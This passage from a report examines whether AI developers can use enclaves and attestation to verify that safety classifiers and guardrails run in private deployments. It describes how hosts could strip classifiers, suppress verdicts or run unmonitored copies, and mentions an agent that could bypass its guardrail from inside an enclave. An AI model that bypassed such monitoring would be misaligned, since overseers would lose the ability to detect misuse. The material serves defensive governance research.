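The wide range comes mostly from communication between the processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates almost as fast as before, but each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. A common model server sends around 185 commands each time it generates a token, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds. Serving many users at once spreads this delay over more tokens, and software that bundles the commands removes most of it. Standard software also made the GPU wait while each new token travelled back to the processor, but the adapted version avoids this.

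The slowdown also depends on the workload. With eight GPUs, the 229-billion-parameter model lost about 14% of its throughput with 256-token answers, but only a few per cent with 2,048-token answers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a similar pattern on the H100, where losses of 4–8% shrank as inputs and batches grew.

Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, and their best results required careful tuning. They also left out the time for attestation and for starting the machine. Loading a model can take longer, since transfers from the processor to the GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second in one of their tests. At those speeds, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of two, which hardly matters for a server that runs for days.

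### Why not rely on cryptography alone?

Cryptographers have two methods that don't require trusting a chip maker, but each provides only part of what an enclave does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integrity, the assurance that the stated program ran, from confidentiality. Zero-knowledge proofs can provide integrity, and homomorphic encryption can provide confidentiality.

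A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a computation followed a stated procedure, and it keeps chosen inputs, such as the weights, secret from whoever checks it. Anthropic is developing this method so that a company can commit to a model and prove that each response came from it, according to *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026). Its system, FlashProve, works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that producing a proof takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally needs to process the input.

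*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why proofs need so many computing resources. AI chips are fast because they calculate with short, approximate numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers that can be 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result, bind them all with cryptographic commitments and move data that may not fit in a GPU's memory.

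These proofs are getting faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by time per parameter and token, and finds FlashProve about 54 times faster than the earlier system zkLLM, partly because it ran on newer hardware. Xia and colleagues also list a blog post in which the company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Most of the other inference systems in their comparison need 0.3 seconds or more per token, on smaller models. If other developers can match Attestable's speed, slow proving will be a much weaker reason to prefer enclaves for integrity. The machine that produces the proof would still have to read the prompt, so a customer that wants to hide its data from the host would also need another safeguard.

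Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that passing a 128-token input through a model with 8 billion parameters took 366 seconds on an H100. Without encryption, an H100 normally does this in a small fraction of a second. The encrypted values are much larger than the originals, and the method supports little beyond addition, multiplication and rearranging values. Other functions need long approximations, and the server must periodically refresh the encrypted data to continue calculating.

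Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the agreed procedure, so the customer gets no proof that the server used the right model or ran a classifier. Their server holds the weights unencrypted, which would expose the developer's model to the customer if the server were on the customer's premises.

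## How could a developer check its safety classifiers through attestation?

Companies that offer attestation mostly offer it to the customer. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties that should be unable to read a customer's prompts, and the customer's proxy checks the enclave to confirm this. OpenAI began testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of businesses in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify, with Private Safety Processing running alongside it. The article leaves open whether the safety checks run inside the attested hardware.

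When a developer's model runs in a bank's own data centre, the developer cannot see inside and wants to check the bank, rather than the other way round. It can request the same signed report that a customer would, but it has to decide which software to approve, and it needs something to withhold from the bank if the check fails.

### Attestation in both directions

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a two-way check that the software company was exploring with Tinfoil, a project for running models in enclaves. The developer checks the enclave before releasing the key to the model's weights. Before sending any data, the customer checks that the enclave is set up to run the approved model and code. The enclave may fetch the encrypted weights only after both checks succeed.

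Suppose the developer and the bank have both approved the measurement c87b, which belongs to a model server with a built-in safety classifier. If the bank removes the classifier, the measurement changes and the developer withholds the key, so the bank can't use the model. The measurement also changes if the developer adds code that copies prompts, and the bank then sends nothing.

Red Hat intends the developer's check to prevent theft of the weights and does not discuss misuse. But the measurement covers the whole program, so if the developer put a classifier in the measured software, the same check would cover it, and the developer would not need to see any prompts.

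An outside auditor can also take part. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino (2025) consider a developer that will not share its weights and an auditor that will not show the developer its test questions. Each loads its own material into an enclave, which runs the test and signs the result for a public registry. Users can then check that they are talking to a model that passed. The result shows how the model performed on a fixed test, but a developer monitoring misuse also needs to know what happens to live traffic.

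### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) describes the two-way arrangement in more detail. The developer wants to keep the model's weights and architecture secret from the customer and the host. The customer wants to keep its prompts and answers secret from the developer and the host. The host wants to assure both that it can't read any of this.

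Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat data confidentiality and model confidentiality as separate aims, and a system can provide one without the other. For example, if the host decrypts each prompt before passing it into the enclave, the weights stay secret but the host can read the prompt.

A developer that wants to check its safeguards in a private deployment must keep both the customer's data and the model confidential. The customer chose the deployment to protect its data, and a customer that could copy the weights could run them without the classifier. Key release, which the design uses to protect the weights from theft, therefore also lets the developer require particular software.

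All the parties should be able to audit the enclave's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to arrange this. The developer and the host can own the source code jointly, or they can publish it so that the customer can read it too.

A developer may worry that open code would let customers study its classifier for weaknesses. But the classifier's weights could presumably arrive separately in encrypted form, as the model's do. The customer could then confirm that the classifier's result leaves the enclave without the prompt, though it could not examine how the classifier reaches its decisions.

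In the paper, the host may be an on-premises service, and one stated use is to install a model at a customer's site without sharing it with the customer. This is close to the bank's case.

But the paper does not cover misuse monitoring, and includes no safety classifier or report to the developer about violations. Its data rules also make monitoring harder. The enclave program may use prompts only as inference strictly requires, and the customer should be able to confirm that the program doesn't save or log them in a way that allows later access. A per-request classifier could fit these rules if everyone agreed to count it as part of inference. It would be much harder to allow a store of past prompts, which both OpenAI and Anthropic consider necessary for finding attacks spread over several requests.

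Some of the paper's precautions against theft would still help with safety. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service and, for particularly risky models, keeping it offline except when an enclave needs the key. They also recommend withdrawing a retired enclave's access to the key, because an attacker could otherwise start an old version with a known flaw and obtain the weights. Similarly, a customer could start an old version with a weaker classifier if the developer forgot to withdraw that version's approval.

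Anthropic briefly mentions in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, that future safeguards may include "requiring a signature from a safety classifier in order to run inference". In the system Anthropic was exploring, most of the inference server runs outside the trusted area, where engineers can change it often, and only a small loader handles decrypted data. Someone could bypass a classifier in the outer part without changing the loader's measurement. But the bypass would fail if the loader rejected every request without the classifier's signature.

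The post doesn't explain how the classifier would produce the signature, and Anthropic calls the work an early sketch. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system for confidential inference, also notes that Anthropic's white paper came without an implementation that others could deploy. The signature is therefore a sensible idea, but publishing it doesn't show that Anthropic could use it to check classifiers on a customer's machines.

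### One request through "confidential-safety"

A small open-source project describes the missing monitoring step by step. difflabai's *confidential-safety* puts the classifiers in the same attested software as the model. Suppose an intruder has stolen a bank employee's password and asks the bank's private model for code to break into a company's server. The request would go through these steps:

1. The prompt travels to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the software inside decrypts it.
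2. The software searches the prompt for known patterns, and classifier models assess it for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and child sexual abuse material.
3. A gate compares the results with the limits in the safety policy. If they are too high, it blocks the request before the model sees it.
4. If the gate lets the prompt through, the model writes an answer.
5. The software checks the answer in the same way. A second gate can release it, block it or remove part of it.
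6. The software adds an entry to a log inside the enclave and sends out a short verdict without any of the user's text.

The request also stops if a component fails. Otherwise, an attacker who crashed the classifier could use the model unchecked. But a fault in the classifier would also stop the bank's legitimate work, so the customer has to accept some loss of reliability.

The safety policy is a file inside the measured software, so a developer that checked the measurement would notice if the bank raised the threshold for blocking cyberattacks. The enclave also provides a hash of the policy and a list of the classifiers on request. This also protects the bank, which can read the policy and confirm that the developer has not added a search for, say, merger plans. However, both sides have to approve every change to the policy.

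difflabai's verdict contains an identification number, the type of risk, the action taken, the policy version and the time, but has no field for severity or the user's account. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also sends a category without content, but includes the severity. If a difflabai deployment served only one bank, the developer would know which bank was involved, but the bank would have to find the stolen account itself. difflabai's project sends the verdict to the company that provides the service, so a developer that only supplied the model would need an arrangement to receive it.

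For detections with more than 99.9% confidence, the software also prepares a report for an authority, such as the FBI for biological weapons. It encrypts the report so that the provider can pass it on but not read it. The report contains the risk, the confidence and a hash of the session's identifier. For child sexual abuse material, it also contains a hash of the content. An investigator would probably have to ask the customer for anything more. A classifier can be wrong even at this level of confidence, so an innocent customer could face an inquiry that the provider knows nothing about.

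A host that controls the network could try to suppress a verdict. The log makes this somewhat easier to notice, because each entry depends on the one before it and the enclave can export a signed count of the entries, which the developer could compare with the verdicts it received. If the host blocked the count too, the developer would receive nothing, which could also happen if the connection failed.

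The project's second set of checks, for AI agents, limits which tools an agent may use and watches its actions during a session for sequences such as exploring a network, listing its weak points and then exploiting one. The response can escalate from a warning to ending the session. These checks would catch some attacks that per-request classifiers miss, but the description covers only patterns within one session, so attackers who divide their work among several sessions or accounts could still get through.

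The classifiers may also run on another machine and sign their results, and the main software then verifies the signatures. But the prompt has to leave the first enclave, which is hard to reconcile with the project's rule that content never leaves the enclave, unless the rule treats both enclaves as one protected area.

This is a small proposal with no reported deployment. Its public repository has three commits (saved sets of changes) and no releases, and the repository's description gives no figures for speed or accuracy. The proposal shows how a developer could arrange the parts, but someone would still have to read the code to confirm that no request can bypass the checks, and test how well the classifiers work.

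### Auditing the software instead of the chats

Gloria Z makes a more general case for this approach in the June 2026 essay on enclaves, written for a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The essay argues that monitoring can be built into the software. If every request has to pass through access controls, safety filters and logging, an auditor can inspect this process without reading the chats. The argument responds to people who assume that preventing misuse requires reading private conversations, and who therefore want to ban private AI products or accept surveillance for the sake of safety.

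The auditor would confirm through attestation that the stated software is running, read that software to decide whether it follows the policy, and account for all the computing power in the facility. The last step matters because the host could start a second, unmonitored copy elsewhere, a problem that a later section discusses. Flagged conversations could go to another private AI system, which would decide what to do under its own privacy rules.

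If the code sends every prompt to a classifier, and attestation shows that this code is running, the developer has good reason to believe that the classifier sees every prompt. An ordinary private server offers the developer no such evidence. Gloria Z suggests that an encrypted service could be easier to audit than an ordinary one, because its operator has to prove what code it runs.

The conclusion still depends on a careful audit. A classifier can be present in the measured software but never run, for example if a setting outside the measurement turns it off. Gloria Z also doubts whether auditors can properly judge a complicated inference system if the developer keeps important parts of it secret.

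*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes making such audits more specific by having the enclave report separate hashes for the model, its filtering and other inference policies, the settings for choosing words, and the serving code. The enclave would also keep a signed log of policy changes, and independent reviewers would compare the active configuration with the published policy. Separate hashes would let a customer see when an update had changed only the filter, which would probably shorten the review.

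Gloria Z hopes commercial demand will fund much of this work, since companies already build enclaves to win customers who care about privacy. That seems likely for the shared parts, such as reproducible builds and better hardware. It is less clear that customers would pay for a feature that lets the developer check on them. They might accept it if it were the only way to run the best models on their own premises.

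The essay is mainly about treaties, which a government might secretly break. Gloria Z considers current enclaves unacceptably vulnerable for that use. A developer whose customer is an ordinary bank faces a much less determined opponent, so weaker hardware may be good enough. A customer that is a government's intelligence service could be as capable an opponent as a government breaking a treaty.

### Which parts of a usage policy can code enforce?

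A program inside an enclave can enforce rules about things it can observe. It can refuse to give anyone instructions for making a nerve agent, limit an AI agent to certain tools and log every request. It can also control access without learning much about the user. Gloria Z suggests accepting only requests signed by an authorisation service, or using a zero-knowledge proof that a user is old enough. Neither the service provider nor the auditor would need to link a person's identity to their chats.

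Rules about identity and purpose are much harder for a classifier to apply. A bank's security tester and a criminal may both ask for the weaknesses in the same login page. The difference is whether the page's owner has given permission, but any user could claim that in the prompt, and the classifier could not check the claim.

Anthropic's staff make some of these decisions. In 2025, Anthropic described giving some users access to models without the usual classifier restrictions on output, after its staff had manually checked whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. An enclave could check that a request carried a valid credential from this kind of vetting, but it could not repeat the vetting or detect that an approved organisation had begun to use the model for something else.

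| Example of a rule | What code in the enclave can do | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| No help with biological weapons | Classify every prompt and answer, and block those above a limit | Whether the classifier recognises a well-disguised request |
| Approved users only | Require a valid signature or credential | Whether the approval was justified, or who is really at the keyboard |
| A record of all use | Add each request to a log that reveals later changes | Whether anyone acts on what the log contains |
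| Security testing only with the owner's permission | Require a credential from someone who has checked the permission | Whether that person checked properly |
| No mass surveillance | Block prompts that openly describe it | What the customer does with many harmless-looking answers |

Mass surveillance is probably the hardest case in the table. A request to summarise a message and name the people in it could come from a help desk or a secret police force. Once the answers leave the enclave, the customer can combine them in its own database, which the developer's software doesn't control.

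Attestation would therefore help most with customers such as a bank, where the developer might mainly fear dangerous content. It would help much less with the Pentagon, where the disputed limits concern autonomous weapons and surveillance. Whether the Pentagon stays within those limits depends largely on how it uses the model's answers, so the developer would still need a contract, and perhaps people with access to the Pentagon's operations.

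### Does it matter who hosts the enclave?

A developer that hosts the enclave already knows whether its classifier is running, so attestation mainly helps the customer. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic runs the detection but does not offer the customer this kind of proof. Wells Fargo's security chief, quoted by Help Net Security, was satisfied with that division of roles: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

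A cloud company's data centre is perhaps the best place for two-way attestation. Neither the developer nor the customer controls the machines, so both have a reason to check them. On Bedrock, for instance, Amazon could run its monitoring software in an enclave and let Anthropic request signed reports showing which version was running. The cloud company also has little reason to help a customer evade the checks, since doing so could damage its reputation. Both sides would still have to trust the cloud company to some extent.

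Attestation is least dependable on the customer's own premises, where the developer most needs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect the host to guarantee that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key and that the hardware measures software correctly. When the customer is the host, the developer would rely on a guarantee from the party it wants to check. In its blog post, Anthropic similarly planned to rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the hypervisor until encrypted connections to AI chips had matured. Relying on the host is reasonable when it is a cloud company under contract, but makes little sense when it is a customer that may want to remove the classifier. The customer also has physical access to the machine, which makes some attacks much easier, as a later section explains.

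On the customer's premises, the developer's main advantage is that it controls the key that decrypts the weights. If the machine is connected to a network, the developer can request a fresh attestation report whenever the enclave starts and withhold the key if the software is out of date. It can also receive the classifier's verdicts, unless the customer blocks them. On an air-gapped machine, someone would have to check the report and supply the key on site or through another offline procedure. The developer would then know which classifier was installed at the start, but could not easily replace it if attackers learned to evade it.

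A developer can also decide that a model is too dangerous to install in an enclave the customer hosts. In a 2025 document on security for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments, OpenAI said that some advanced models may carry risks incompatible with certain deployment environments. Customers that insist on hosting the enclave themselves may therefore have to accept a less capable model.

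## What have the prototypes shown?

No published test shows a developer checking its own safety classifier inside a customer's deployment of a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). Researchers have built several of the necessary parts, but mostly with small or openly available models. The prototype closest to the bank's case attests a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and outputs.

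### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator that offers an AI agent online and claims to run a safety guardrail. Users can't see whether it does. The operator may have skipped the guardrail or set it up wrongly, and won't publish the whole agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

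Jin and colleagues therefore split the software into a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, and a private agent. Everything the agent reads, writes or does with a tool passes through the wrapper. The enclave measures the wrapper at launch and loads the agent afterwards, so a user can work out the expected measurement from the published code without learning anything about the agent.

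For each answer, the enclave produces a signed report with the measurement and a second hash, called a commitment:

$$d = H(x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the user's message and $r$ is the response. After checking the signature and the measurement as usual, the user hashes the message and response and compares the result with $d$. Without the commitment, the operator could attach a valid report to an answer that never went through the guardrail.

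The prototype runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. A small server inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model, so the agent can't avoid the guardrail by calling a model directly. Jin and colleagues also put the agent on the messaging app Telegram. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and wants proof with the answer. The proof in the Telegram version covers only the response, so it doesn't show which question the agent was answering.

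Jin and colleagues then simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed report in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The user's check caught every change. This confirms that the prototype works as intended, but hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes. An attack from inside the enclave is a harder case. Jin and colleagues warn that a private agent able to run its own commands there might bypass the guardrail, and they suggest limiting the private part to text instructions.

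The enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower:

| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Encryption and the network relays inside the enclave cause the delay. Producing each signed report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user about 5 milliseconds. The timings varied a lot, so the percentages are approximate. A user chatting with an agent would probably not mind an extra second.

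The enclave also cost 18.5 times as much per hour, at $0.192 instead of $0.0104, but it ran on a much larger machine. OpenClaw can run on a t3.micro, one of AWS's smallest machines, while the enclave version used an m5.xlarge because the operating system, the guardrail and their supporting software had to fit in memory. A developer that serves a large model already needs a machine much bigger than a t3.micro, so its costs would probably rise by a far smaller factor.

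In Jin and colleagues' system, the operator of an agent proves something to its users, whereas the developer serving the bank wants proof from a machine that the bank may control. Their system also lets the operator read the messages, since the operator usually passes them between the user and the agent, but a developer monitoring a bank must not see the bank's messages.

The models also ran outside the enclave. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail called Llama Guard 3 the same way to judge whether the text was safe. The signed report therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to a particular service and applied the verdict that came back, but not what software that service ran. A user who accepts the proof still has to trust the service, and the guardrail can make mistakes even when it runs correctly.

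### Linking an answer to a particular model

A developer could avoid relying on an outside service by putting the classifier's weights inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues did this with a whole language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in their prototype for secret audits. Their protocol has three steps:

1. If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and signs the hashes of both versions. Outsiders can then confirm that the small version came from the full one.
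2. The developer and the auditor send the model and the test to an enclave in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, together with hashes of the model and the test.
3. When users want to talk to the model, a new enclave loads it and compares its hash with the published one. If they differ, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

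A user can keep this statement and check later that the answer came from a model with that score. If the answer reveals a fault in the audit, the user can show the statement to a regulator. But the statement doesn't show whether a classifier screened the answer. Every user session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory. This protects users from leftover data, but it would also prevent monitors from comparing requests over time, which OpenAI and Anthropic consider necessary.

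The prototype ran on a Nitro Enclave without a GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to 4-bit numbers. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it answered 51.4% correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. On ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke harmful answers, 2.4% of its responses were toxic, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model. On XSum, a test of summarizing news articles, its summaries were somewhat less similar to the reference summaries than the uncompressed model's were.

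The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the GPU produced 202. Most of this gap comes from the lack of a GPU, since the compressed model reached only 2.04 tokens per second on the same number of processor cores without an enclave. A classifier of this size would therefore be far too slow for live traffic on such a machine, with or without attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure seems to be for an ordinary processor rather than the enclave. They list prices per 100,000 tokens of $0.12 for the GPU, $2.61 for the processor and $5.80 for the enclave, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. They expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times. More recent measurements of confidential GPUs mostly show losses below 20%, which suggests that even this estimate was pessimistic.

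*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used a GPU, an NVIDIA H100, with an Intel TDX virtual machine. The enclave signs a statement that a certain operation turned certain inputs into certain outputs. The operation may be a test of a model, but it may also be preparing a dataset, training, fine-tuning or compressing a model, or answering a prompt. The statement identifies the model and data by their hashes, so a regulator can check it without seeing either. Several statements can form a chain. For example, one could show that a developer fine-tuned a model on an approved dataset, and the next that this model gave a particular answer.

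Training is difficult to attest because the data may not fit in the enclave's memory. The program instead reads records from a disk in random order, and the host could change them at any time. Hashing the records one after another would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which ignores the order:

$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b}$$

The function $h$ turns each record $b$ into a number, and $M_b$ counts how often the program read that record. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, and the system uses a form of arithmetic that keeps the result to a fixed size. PAL\*M also attaches each record's position before hashing it. If the host swaps two records, the positions no longer match and the final value changes.

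Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, and used three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters for most other tests. They compared PAL\*M with the same work in an enclave without these extra statements. For fine-tuning, the statements took at most about 2% of the total time. For a short test of single questions on Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the total from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because hashing the model took 27 seconds. In a session of 50 questions, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds, because the system hashed the model once for the whole session. A developer could presumably also hash a classifier just once if it stays in memory for days.

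The PAL\*M paper also checks its protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving security properties. The proof assumes that the chips work correctly, and the paper does not consider physical attacks. Leaving those out is reasonable for a guarded data centre but less so for a server in the customer's own building. The paper does not define a statement that a classifier has screened an answer, although PAL\*M lets developers add new kinds of statement.

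*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) comes closer to recording a classifier's verdict, but it is only a proposal. It describes a public agency that uses a model to help score research grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant should still be able to appeal.

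For each application, the enclave would sign a bundle with the scores, the time, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the model's full input. An auditor could then confirm that the announced model and rules scored the right file and that nobody changed the scores later. The bundle wouldn't show that the scores were fair. Bicakci points out that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved versions, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it.

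A bank appealing a suspension could use a similar bundle to show which version of the safety policy the classifier had applied and to which request. But the bank would still have to reveal the request for anyone to judge whether the classifier was right.

### Tests with larger and secret models

Other groups have used enclaves to let outsiders test a developer's model. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal with public material. It used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

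The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest preparing the test and approving the code. A developer that often updates its classifier could face a similar delay with every customer, unless the customers let an auditor approve updates for them.

In August 2026, Google announced tests of one of its own models in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is lightweight and has secret weights. AVERI, an AI verification institute, used unreleased safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not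 see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

A developer had thus placed secret weights in the same enclave as another organisation's secret text, as a private deployment would also require. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two sides were supposed to check each other's code. Each side could hide parts of its code if those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave.

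Google's model depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system builds because these need private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from Google, but Google developed the model, hosted it and took part in the attestation. The enclave probably made the prompts much less likely to leak into training data by accident, but it protected them less well against deliberate cheating by Google. A bank that let the model's developer host its private deployment would be in much the same position.

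The largest model in these tests was GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil provided the enclave service, describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran the model on eight H200 GPUs to find out whether auditors could study a model's internal activity without taking its weights away. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that records each layer's activity as the model runs.

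Confidential mode slowed the model server by 33% to 38% when the tool was running, compared with the 5% to 7% that Tinfoil reports for ordinary use. The tool itself caused little of the difference. A model server normally records the GPU's commands once and replays them for every token, but the tool can't copy anything during a replay. With replay off, the processor has to send hundreds of separate commands for each token, and confidential mode delays each one. With replay off and no tool running, the slowdown was already 33%.

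Turning replay off slows any machine, but it slows one in confidential mode more. In one set of measurements, the time rose from 0.45 to 1.59 seconds without confidential mode and from 0.49 to 2.11 seconds with it. A safety classifier that reads only text would avoid this problem, but one that reads the model's internal activity might not. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers the tool has to read, but leave this for future work.

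Pour Demain tested the tool and the controls on who may use it, but it has only proposed the full arrangement between a developer with secret weights and an outside auditor. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design, with a standard interface for auditors and limits on what they can take away. It rates the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

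### Who has proved what to whom?

| Work | Who proves what to whom | Hardware | Model | Built or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | An agent's operator proves to users that a guardrail ran | AWS Nitro Enclave | GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), both outside the enclave | Built |
| Schnabl and colleagues | A developer proves to users that an audited model gave the answer | AWS Nitro Enclave, no GPU | 8 billion parameters, compressed | Built |
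| Chantasantitam and colleagues | A developer proves to regulators or customers how it trained, tested or used a model | Intel TDX and one H100 | 124 million to 8 billion parameters | Built |
| Bicakci | A public agency proves to an auditor which model and rules scored an application | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | None | Proposed |
| Trask and colleagues, 2024 rehearsal | The enclave's attestation shows a developer and an evaluator what software will handle their material | AMD SEV-SNP and an H100 | GPT-2 | Built, with public material |
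| Trask and colleagues, 2026 Gemini test | The same, but the evaluator could not inspect all the code | Intel TDX and one H100 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Built |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | The enclave's attestation shows a developer and an auditor that the agreed test ran | Eight H200s | About 744 billion parameters | Feasibility test built; full audit proposed |

None of these tests had a customer host the enclave while the developer checked it from outside. Only the Gemini test put a developer's secret weights at risk, and it ran in the cloud of the developer's own company. OpenAI's trial of Private Inference would come closer to the bank's case if its safety checks turn out to run inside the attested hardware.

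The remaining work may be more product development than basic research. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rates attested inference in enclaves as "near-term" and suggests that companies could meet a legal requirement for it within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure. That rating covers proof of which model produced an answer. A developer would also have to put its classifier in the measured software and find a customer willing to run it. Tinfoil is inviting proposals for "safeguards you'd want to run inside someone else's enclave".

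## What can be verified in current confidential AI services?

Several companies now sell or test inference inside enclaves. They use attestation to show customers, and sometimes outside auditors, that the host can't read the prompts. No published account of these services describes one that lets a model's developer verify that its safety classifier is running.

This is partly because customers are the ones asking for proof. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. A company that wants such customers has a reason to prove that it can't read their data.

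### Consumer systems from Apple, Google and Meta

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI tasks that are too demanding for the user's device. Meta's Private Processing lets people use AI on their WhatsApp messages, and Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a security researcher's essay from about December 2025, compares the three. In each, the user's device is supposed to check the server's signed report before it sends a prompt.

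These systems also try to hide who sent each request. Under the Oblivious HTTP protocol, the user's device encrypts the request and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's IP address but can't read the request, which it forwards to the AI company's server without the address. Apple uses Cloudflare and Fastly as relays, and this protection depends on them not colluding with Apple.

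This protects privacy but makes misuse monitoring harder. If a classifier detected a request for help with a weapon, the system could refuse to answer, but it generally couldn't tell the developer which account to suspend.

Of the three, the essay describes a safety classifier inside an enclave only for Meta. Meta runs a model called Output Guard in its own enclave to check whether summaries of users' messages comply with Meta's standards. This resembles the second gate in difflabai's proposal, which checks the model's answer before releasing it. Meta's version is in commercial use, so a company can evidently run such a check at scale.

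Apple has a fraud check instead. When Apple's system issues an access token (a credential that lets the device use the service), it passes on eight bits that only the enclave processes. Apple hasn't disclosed what they contain. Eight bits can represent 256 values, enough for a safety signal with 16 categories and 16 severity levels. But Apple presumably issues the token before the prompt arrives, so the bits probably describe the device or account rather than the request.

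Outsiders can inspect each system only in part. Apple has published the source code of some security-critical components and offers researchers a virtual copy of the system. Meta has released two detailed audit reports. However, neither company had fully reproducible builds when the essay appeared, so a researcher could read Apple's code but not confirm that Apple's servers run exactly that code. Google had published a summary of an outside audit but no source code. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* still described Google's privacy claims as hard to verify because researchers had neither the source nor a binary.

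Apple also X-rays and photographs the circuit boards of its servers during manufacture and compares the pictures with reference images. It later repeats this on a sample of the servers in use. These checks make it harder to alter the hardware secretly, but users can't inspect the pictures.

### Cohere's service as an example

Cohere launched Model Vault Encrypted on 16 September 2026, at the same price as its ordinary single-tenant service. Cohere makes the models and operates the service, and a cloud company provides the machines.

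The customer's proxy, the small program that checks the enclave before sending a prompt, treats almost every other party as a possible attacker. Cohere lists itself first among the untrusted parties, followed by the cloud company, the Kubernetes software that assigns work to machines, the load balancer that spreads requests among them, and the network. The program that creates each virtual machine is also untrusted, since the proxy checks the machine afterwards.

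The customer still has to trust its own computers, the chip makers' hardware and firmware, the build process and the programs inside the enclave. Some of the firmware is closed source, so the customer can't read it, but attestation can confirm that it is genuine and which version is running.

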